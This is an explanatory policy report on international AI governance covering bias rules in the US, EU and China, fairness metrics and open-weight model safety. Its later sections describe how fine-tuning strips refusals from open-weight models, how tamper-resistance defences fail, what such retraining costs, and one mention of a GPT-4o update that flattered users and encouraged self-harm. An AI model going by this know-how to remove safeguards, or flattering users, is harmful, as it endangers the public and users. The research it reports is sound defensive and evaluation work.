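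The change of American government fits the timing of the decline better. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, and the refusals over the Paris statement and the safety report followed. Britain's government promised to regulate AI after winning power in 2024 but has since prioritised American investment, according to Chatham House. Cooperation recovered after the July incidents under the same American president, so a government's position can also shift when the danger becomes more obvious.

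Distrust of regulation is harder to separate from the fear of losing an AI race, because that fear is one of the main arguments against regulation. Some American officials, however, object to international rules on principle and would probably do so even if China had no AI industry. The two motives also overlap in Europe, where France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, got the EU to weaken its planned rules for general-purpose models. Chatham House also points out that regulators often lack the staff and computing power to test models themselves, so even a government that wanted to enforce a standard might have to rely on what developers told it.

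Trade conflict could still undo some of the recovery. The November rules restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts doubt that Trump can deliver all he has promised Xi now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Bessent says competition won't affect the agreement on military AI, but neither that agreement nor the dialogue has yet been through a serious trade dispute.

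## Why do governments disagree about what makes a model biased?

Since 2025 governments have mostly dropped bias from their joint work on AI safety, and they would probably struggle to agree on it anyway because their laws approach it differently. US government purchasing rules treat some attempts to make models fairer as bias. EU law mainly addresses discrimination against people, while Chinese rules also require a model's answers to fit official values.

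### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and requires those models to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them.

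The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. Its definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, which most people would call bias. But it also includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many researchers use to explain discrimination. Brookings describes Trump's view as the inverse of Joe Biden's, which emphasised protecting people from unlawful discrimination by AI.

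In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) softened the order's wording. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* repeats both principles but leaves out the phrase "such as DEI". OMB requires agencies to collect documents from vendors, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model, but sets no minimum test score. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use matched pairs of prompts on political topics.

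The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, went further in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and most references to "unbiased AI principles" have gone. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she doesn't know exactly what this phrase means.

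The Defense Department kept both principles in its guidance that month. The department gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer may violate these principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. So two parts of the same government now use different wording to buy the same kind of product.

### Europe's duty to look for discrimination

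The EU's AI Act deals with bias mainly through the data used to build high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Article 10*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to check these data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system.

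EU law prohibits indirect as well as direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good reason. A provider therefore has to consider a system's effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

The US government is moving the other way. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to make it a low priority to enforce rules against unintended unequal effects. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that a separate order on contractors' diversity programmes covers only intentional discrimination, according to Arnold & Porter's *DEI-Fined* (2026). That order isn't about AI, and American workers can still sue employers over unequal effects. But the order shows how much the federal government has narrowed its idea of discrimination.

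To check for unequal effects, a provider needs to know which people belong to which group, but European privacy law normally restricts the use of data on ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception when such data are strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers can't use the exception if synthetic or anonymised data would be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The July 2026 amendments that created the exception also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, so many companies may use sensitive data to look for bias before the Act requires them to.

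### China's rules on generated content

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require generated content to align with "socialist core values". They ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, according to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*. The rules also require developers to prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, sex and age, so they overlap with European law more than their reputation suggests.

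Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods developers use to make models safe work equally well for censorship. Training that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre. They propose treating such training as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information. This is a more neutral test than any one government's list of forbidden ideas. But governments also disagree about how far national security or public order can justify limits on those rights, so they would probably still dispute which training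 counts as misuse.

### How one answer can pass and fail

Suppose a student asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Refusing to answer would satisfy the Chinese rules but fail the American truth-seeking principle. A full account of how soldiers killed protesters would do the reverse. Article 10 of the EU AI Act would probably not apply to either answer, because it covers high-risk systems and a general chatbot usually isn't one.

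The American and European rules can conflict too. Suppose a developer finds that its model describes nearly every engineer as a man, and retrains it until half the engineers it describes are women. If the model helps screen job applicants, a European regulator could see this as a reasonable way to reduce bias. Because women hold far fewer than half of engineering jobs, an American agency might see it as "manipulation of racial or sexual representation", which the order counts as DEI. The underlying disagreement is over whether a model should describe the world as it is or avoid reinforcing its inequalities.

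The developer could probably still sell the model in both places. Trump's order allows vendors to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing any ideological judgments, for example in the model's specifications. GSA's clause also requires contractors to disclose changes made to comply with foreign governments' requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. These changes would presumably include retraining for the AI Act. In China, however, disclosure would not make the full account of Tiananmen Square acceptable.

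The developer of a closed model can use different filters in different countries, but open-weight developers usually publish one set of weights for everyone. Any slant they train into the model to satisfy one government therefore reaches users everywhere.

### Why a score can't be fair in every sense

Even governments that cared only about treating groups equally would have to decide what to make equal. That choice was at issue in a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher risk. The software's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true.

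Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 50 percent will reoffend, and in group B, 20 percent will. In both groups the tool misses 20 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 80 percent of its high-risk labels are correct.

- **Group A:** 500 people will reoffend, and the tool finds 400 of them. Since 80 percent of its labels are correct, it must label 500 people in total, 100 of them wrongly. That is 20 percent of the 500 people who won't reoffend.
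- **Group B:** 200 people will reoffend, and the tool finds 160 of them. It labels 200 people in total, 40 of them wrongly. That is 5 percent of the 800 people who won't reoffend.

A harmless person in group A is therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk label, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. Chouldechova's formula gives the same result:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

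The base rate, p, is the share of the group that will reoffend. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of future reoffenders the tool misses. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 percent, for group B. If the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, at least one of PPV, FNR and the false positive rate must differ between the groups, except in trivial cases such as a tool that labels nobody high-risk.

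A standard can require any two of the rates to be equal, but the third will then differ:

| Rates kept equal | Rate that differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels (80%) and missed reoffenders (20%) | Harmless people labelled high risk | 20% | 5% |
| Harmless people labelled high risk (20%) and missed reoffenders (20%) | Correct labels | 80% | 50% |
| Correct labels (80%) and harmless people labelled high risk (5%) | Missed reoffenders | 80% | 20% |

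A defendant who won't reoffend would probably care most about not being wrongly labelled likely to reoffend. A judge needs the label to mean the same thing for everyone, and a future victim would want the tool to miss as few reoffenders as possible. More data or better intentions can't settle whose interest should come first, although a more accurate tool would reduce how much the others lose.

Instead, the four-fifths test that Americans use in hiring compares how often each group is selected. In the first row of the table, the tool labels 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, so the groups are far from equal by that measure too.

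The base rates may themselves be biased. Courts usually know about arrests rather than crimes, so a heavily policed group can appear to reoffend more often than it does. If the tool's scores then bring that group more police attention, its recorded rate will rise further. Article 10 requires providers to pay special attention to such loops, in which a system's outputs influence its future data, but it doesn't specify which error rates to equalise.

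National law can also rule out some solutions. Using a different cut-off score for each group is often the simplest way to bring error rates closer together, but American law has banned this for employment tests since 1991 if the groups are defined by race or sex. The formula applies only when a prediction turns out to be right or wrong, so it does not help with political slant, where people often dispute the right answer.

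### What technical standards require

The main international standards on bias leave these choices to the organisation that uses them. A 2021 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, TR 24027, describes where bias comes from and several ways to measure it, but contains no requirements. TS 12791 (2024) covers how to treat unwanted bias, from design to retirement, in systems that sort or score people or things. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals with procedures, and it doesn't set a maximum acceptable gap between groups.

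In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has been drafting two standards for the AI Act, one on managing bias and one on the quality of datasets. The convenor of one of the committee's working groups quotes Article 10's list of duties in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport). The phrase "appropriate measures" in that list gives the drafters a lot of discretion. They could set a maximum difference in error rates, or tell each provider to choose a measure, justify it and record the results.

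A procedural standard is more likely, because the same standard has to work for hiring, credit and policing, and different mistakes matter most in each. Engineers on a standards committee also have little authority to decide which group should suffer more errors. But under a purely procedural standard, two companies could make opposite choices and both comply.

China's technical standard for generative AI services prescribes the test results a model must achieve. In the version published in February 2024, at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to test questions had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list, and could refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions on a list it was supposed to answer. The tests cover discrimination as well as political content, and pass marks are easier to set when the state decides which answers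 are correct.

### How safety institutes dropped bias

Bias was part of the safety agenda in 2023. The Bletchley declaration named fairness and bias mitigation as issues to address. When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute that November, it said the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

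The American government also changed its approach to bias in AI. NIST's 2023 guide to managing AI risks listed managing harmful bias as a feature of trustworthy AI. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside researchers working with its safety institute, and had told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to DEI and misinformation from the guide.

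Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, connects these changes to rivalry. He writes that if winning the AI race matters most, freedom from bias matters only as far as it affects the outcome. The safety institutes and NIST's standards work, he says, narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), where failures could threaten national security. However, CAISI still tests Chinese models for Communist Party narratives, so the US government continues to treat political bias as a concern in a rival's models.

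### Did leaving bias out help?

The case for a narrower agenda is that governments can agree on some dangers without sharing values. Werbach compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent an accidental launch. A test of whether a model can break into a company's network also means much the same to British, American and Chinese officials. Britain and the United States could assess Kimi K3 together without first agreeing on whether its answers about Taiwan were biased.

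Even so, there is little evidence that dropping bias made agreement possible. At Bletchley, governments signed a text that mentioned bias, probably because it didn't define the term. Years after the agenda narrowed, they still have no shared limits on dangerous capabilities. Another obstacle, Werbach points out, is that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value, so neither the United States nor China is likely to give them up. The narrower agenda probably did help the British and American institutes keep working together after Trump returned to office.

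One objection to the narrower agenda is that it left out some of the most common harms. A person is much more likely to lose a job or a loan because of a biased model than to be the victim of an AI-assisted biological attack. Employers in many countries can use the same model, but the institutes with the staff and computers to test it no longer treat unfair hiring as part of their work, so national regulators have to take it on.

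Governments haven't abandoned the subject completely. The Council of Europe's AI convention commits its parties to equality and non-discrimination, and ISO and IEC include both American and Chinese members. But none of these bodies tests models as the safety institutes do.

Werbach suggests that American and Chinese cooperation on how to assess AI could be largely technical. For hiring or credit systems, that could mean publishing all three error rates for each group and letting each government decide which differences to forbid. Governments could then compare results without agreeing on a definition of fairness, but they would still need reliable data on who was qualified for a job or would have repaid a loan.

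## Can safeguards be made to survive public release?

Even if governments agreed on how to test a model, people could still alter an open-weight model after it had passed. No safeguard yet reliably prevents this. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes some abilities slower and more expensive to restore, but it works against only some dangers, and nobody has shown that it reduces bias. Developers can also test how dangerous a model could become if someone altered it to cause harm, then delay, limit or cancel its release.

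### Why refusals are easy to undo

Training a model to refuse requests changes how it responds but mostly leaves the underlying ability in place. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still have the knowledge to explain it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training on a related task can bring a hidden ability back.

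*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress its refusals. A few examples couldn't teach a model chemistry, so any chemistry in its answers must come from knowledge it already had. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too, so a company could accidentally remove some of a model's safeguards while adapting it for customer service.

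### A test of 21 models

Hossain and Kowal's team, led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, searching for the most damaging settings each time. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A modification counted only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the worst results could come from models that comply with everything but are too damaged to be useful. One Qwen model's general score fell from 59 to 18 percent when the researchers ignored the limit.

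All 21 models failed, each with at least one modification that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. Ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Five of the 21 were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. TAR, the best of these defences, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12. It also cut the model's general score from about 45 to 18 percent before any tampering, although 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much ability.

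The researchers then applied seven defences themselves, to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack. A defence called Booster, for example, cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under the weaker attack, but the score was at least 0.82 under a full-strength one. Defences like this may help against careless tampering but do little against a determined attacker.

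University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models. But most of the testing was on models with eight billion weights or fewer, which are far smaller than Kimi K3. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to modify.

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of examples. But the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

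### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can instead try to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full set of documents and others on filtered sets. Their software searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed any document with two or more such terms, about 8 percent of the total. A more selective version used a small language model to review flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

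The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 percent. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

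The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

An attacker with the right text could still afford the fine-tuning, which took about 17 hours on two advanced chips and would cost roughly $170 at $5 per chip-hour. Obtaining the text may be harder. The researchers used an existing collection that, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. But if one person succeeded and shared the result, others would not have to repeat the work.

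Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made them much worse at using the abstract. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

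O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. But human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical papers, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Partially filtering training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without this reduction.

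### What later studies add

*Deep Ignorance* left open whether filtering would work in other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested it on models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their performance on other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. But a single fine-tuning run on the excluded data cost about $50. An attacker who can easily obtain the missing data doesn't face the main obstacle O'Brien and colleagues relied on.

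*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why filtered models are slow to retrain. It argues that removing every dangerous document from the training data ensures the weights contain nothing learned from those documents, but doesn't determine how quickly the model could learn the subject later. The model may already have learned much of what it needs from harmless documents.

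The researchers rearranged the weights (the internal numbers) of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its outputs. In their limited attack, it then became slower to retrain than the filtered model, even though they had removed no data. The finding applies to these runs, and an attacker who retrains all the weights might get a different result. It still means that slow retraining alone doesn't prove that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

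Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistance training might work better if developers did it during the main phase of training instead of afterwards. *DETER* (2026) takes this approach to suppress medical knowledge and compares the results with filtering. Its largest model has about one billion weights, so the method is untested at the size of a leading open-weight model. Attacks in the study were slower when the attacker used a different training algorithm from the developer's, so a defence may look stronger than it is if testers don't try the developer's algorithm.

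### Why biology may be easier than hacking or bias

Filtering seems to suit knowledge that is precise and appears in a small share of documents. A model is unlikely to work out the details of a rare laboratory technique from newspapers and novels. Finding a flaw in a program, however, draws on the same skills as fixing one, so a filter that removed everything useful to a hacker would probably also remove much of what makes the model good at programming.

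Developers could still remove narrower material, such as finished attack code, from the training data, but a capable programmer might be able to reinvent it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can work for skills like these, where harmful and useful abilities are closely intertwined. The case against it therefore rests on reasoning about how programming works rather than on tests showing that filtering fails.

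General tendencies are harder to filter out than facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers removed toxic or other harmful text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. This may be because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

Bias probably belongs with these tendencies. A model can learn to prefer younger job applicants from millions of ordinary sentences, in which case there is no small set of documents to delete. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor *TamperBench* measured unequal treatment or political slant, so a model could do well in both and still discriminate.

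These defences could make some biases harder to correct. A developer that filtered every account of the Tiananmen Square killings out of its training data might produce a model that still lacked this information after ordinary fine-tuning. Weights that resist harmful changes might also resist a company's attempt to remove a hiring bias, although nobody appears to have tested this.

### Testing the worst case before release

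If safeguards won't last, a developer needs to know what its model could do without them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss by attacking the model themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

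The results show why testing only the released version is misleading. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above human experts on those questions, but it remained below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI compared these modified versions of gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its High level of danger, and they scored lower than o3 overall. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, even after this training.

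Wallace and colleagues also examined whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the same level. They didn't give the competing models the same additional training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI was judging its own product, although an outside biosecurity group, SecureBio, helped with some of the tests.

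When many developers compare each release only with existing models, small increases can add up to a large one. If ten successive models each score 3 points higher than the best one available, every developer can say that its own release added little, but together they have raised the top score by 30 points. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, as OpenAI had with its High level.

Few developers have reported testing whether their models' safeguards survive deliberate tampering. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for the ten most-downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, taking one family from each developer. Six developers mentioned curating data for safety, but only gpt-oss's developer reported a tampering test. None mentioned tamper-resistance training or staged release. Some developers may have done this work without publishing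 it.

### Between open and closed

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it with a staged release, giving a small group access first and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. This would help with faults that appear only in use. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

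Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access through its own interface, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The staged release gave defenders a head start but didn't stop people from modifying the model afterwards.

Z.ai could also have stopped at the second stage, keeping the model available only to vetted users such as university researchers and security companies. This approach preserves some of the benefits of openness while the developer retains control. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and users can no longer be sure of keeping access to the model.

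Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which users run part of a model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the published weights is even less practical, because current methods only handle models with tens of millions of weights.

A simpler approach is to publish a weaker model, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss but kept the more capable o3 closed. This limits the danger even if every safeguard fails, but it gives researchers and businesses less to work with. It also protects the public less once another developer publishes a stronger model.

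### When is a model too dangerous to publish?

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026) proposes three zones to guide decisions. Concordia AI is an AI safety and governance organisation.

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the safeguards or train the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer should release the model in stages or restrict who can use it.
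- **Red:** The model has crossed a red line, such as one for cyberattacks or biological threats. The developer should suspend the release.

The framework sets a lower threshold for unacceptable danger in an open model than it would for a closed one. A capability that is acceptable behind a company's filters may be unacceptable in a model anyone can alter, so developers should assess the most dangerous capabilities a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. They should also consider how well society could cope. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once companies have fixed most of the flaws it can find.

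The zones depend on measurements that researchers don't yet know how to make reliably, as a comparison with the gaps listed by Casper and colleagues shows:

| What the framework asks of developers | What researchers still can't do |
|---|---|
| Estimate the worst an attacker could make of the model | Agree on which modifications to test, or test them all at a reasonable cost |
| Judge how long safeguards will last | Build ones that reliably survive more than several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, except by filtering data |
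| Filter hazardous training data | Say how well filtering works for hacking, in many languages or in much larger models |
| Monitor modified copies after release | Make identifying marks that survive ordinary changes, or trace the ancestry of every model on a large hosting site |

Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge many of these gaps and say that risk estimates for open-weight models should carry wider uncertainty. They are less cautious about filtering, writing that a user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned. That is true, but *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study both suggest that a user with the right data could afford to try teaching the model that capability.

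Weak safeguards matter least in the green zone, because a model there has to be acceptably safe without them. The yellow zone is harder to apply. Staged release gives companies time to fix software flaws and testers time to look for problems, but it does not make the safeguards harder to remove once the weights are released. The case for withholding the weights therefore remains as strong as it was at the start, unless society has become better protected in the meantime or the tests have shown that the model is less dangerous than its developer feared.

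The framework lists embedded bias among the flaws that can spread from one model to many products, but its red lines don't cover bias. It also leaves the overall decision to judgement instead of a score, and acknowledges that people will reach different conclusions about the same model. Z.ai helped to write these rules and would apply them to its own releases, which it has a commercial interest in rating green.

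## Which laws and controls reach a publicly released model?

Laws can bind the developer before release, the websites that host copies of the model, the people who use it and the companies that supply chips for training future models. No law can recall a model from every computer that has a copy. The EU regulates developers of open-weight models directly. The US government has no mandatory safety rules for these developers and relies mainly on limiting China's access to chips.

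### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, uploading a model to a public download site counts as offering it, so the Act covers Zhipu and Moonshot as well as the French company Mistral. Developers of open models are exempt from some duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm:

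| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely. Under the guidelines, a licence that makes large commercial users negotiate separate terms doesn't qualify. Some newer Chinese licences contain this condition, so developers who release models under them may have to provide the same documents as developers of closed models.

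The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of weights the model uses per token and by the number of training tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, uses 32 billion weights per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24. This puts one of the best open-weight models of its time well below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds, including its abilities or number of users, but designation is not automatic.

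Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may struggle to collect fines from a Chinese company with no business in Europe. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but withdrawing an open-weight model would only stop new downloads from the developer's own page.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

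A company that modifies someone else's model can become its provider under the Act and take on a provider's duties for the changes it made. The guidelines set the usual threshold at a modification that uses one third as much computing as training the original did.

For a model the size of Kimi K2, the threshold of one third of the computation used in training is about 10^24 calculations. A good home graphics card performs around 10^14 a second, so ten minutes of work to remove a model's safeguards takes about 6 × 10^16, roughly 17 million times below the threshold. The threshold spares small companies from paperwork when they adapt a model for customer service, but it also spares people who remove safeguards, because it is based on how much computing a change took and not on how dangerous the change is.

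The Act's rules can still apply to a model whose developer clearly excludes the EU from its release. If another company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines.

### The American testing framework

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a voluntary testing programme. The head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences and doesn't mention open weights.

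Officials finished the detailed framework in early August and showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

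Press reports based on unnamed sources agree that the framework exempts open-weight models but differ on which ones. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that it exempts those made by American companies. The Straits Times, in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reported that it exempts Chinese ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, wrote that it exempts open models in general.

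All three could be right, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines covered models as closed ones. The exemption for open-weight models may not last, because officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to them, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

Exempting Chinese models makes little difference, since a voluntary American programme couldn't make Moonshot take part. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the programme was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The exemption for American models matters more. A company would be expected to submit a dangerous model for review before offering it on its own servers, but not before publishing the weights, which it could never take back. Few American open-weight models are close to the frontier, so this exemption may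 not have mattered yet.

For closed models, the programme may be less voluntary than it sounds. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes a similar complaint in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework is also a poor basis for a shared standard because its rules are secret, so companies without access to them can't tell whether their rivals comply.

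Some American states have compulsory rules. California's law covers both open and closed models, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes many that publish weights.

A federal law requiring approval before release would face constitutional problems. Courts might treat publishing weights as protected speech. The law would then need to provide clear criteria, quick decisions, a good reason for each refusal and a way for developers to appeal. Congress would also have to give some agency the power to license models, which none has now.

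### What hosting sites have to do

Hosting sites look like a promising place to act, because a few accounts publish most of the compressed copies of modified models. On Hugging Face, a developer can "gate" a model, requiring users to share their contact details and accept its terms before downloading, or to wait for the developer's approval. But gating is the developer's choice, and it fails once someone with access uploads an ungated copy.

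The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to let people report illegal content. A site that knows about such content and leaves it up can become liable for it, but no site has to search for it. A language model that answers every request isn't illegal in itself, so a site can receive a report about one and leave it online. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The requirement covers the image but not the model that made it.

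Payment companies have sometimes done more than the law to restrict released models. The image-model site Civitai banned models made to depict real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban probably still made many of the models harder to find.

A legal duty on hosting sites would work best for models with an obviously illegal purpose. Moderators would have to guess how people intend to use a general language model that lacks safeguards. Closing the biggest redistributors' accounts would inconvenience casual users more than determined criminals.

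### Criminal bans on abusive tools

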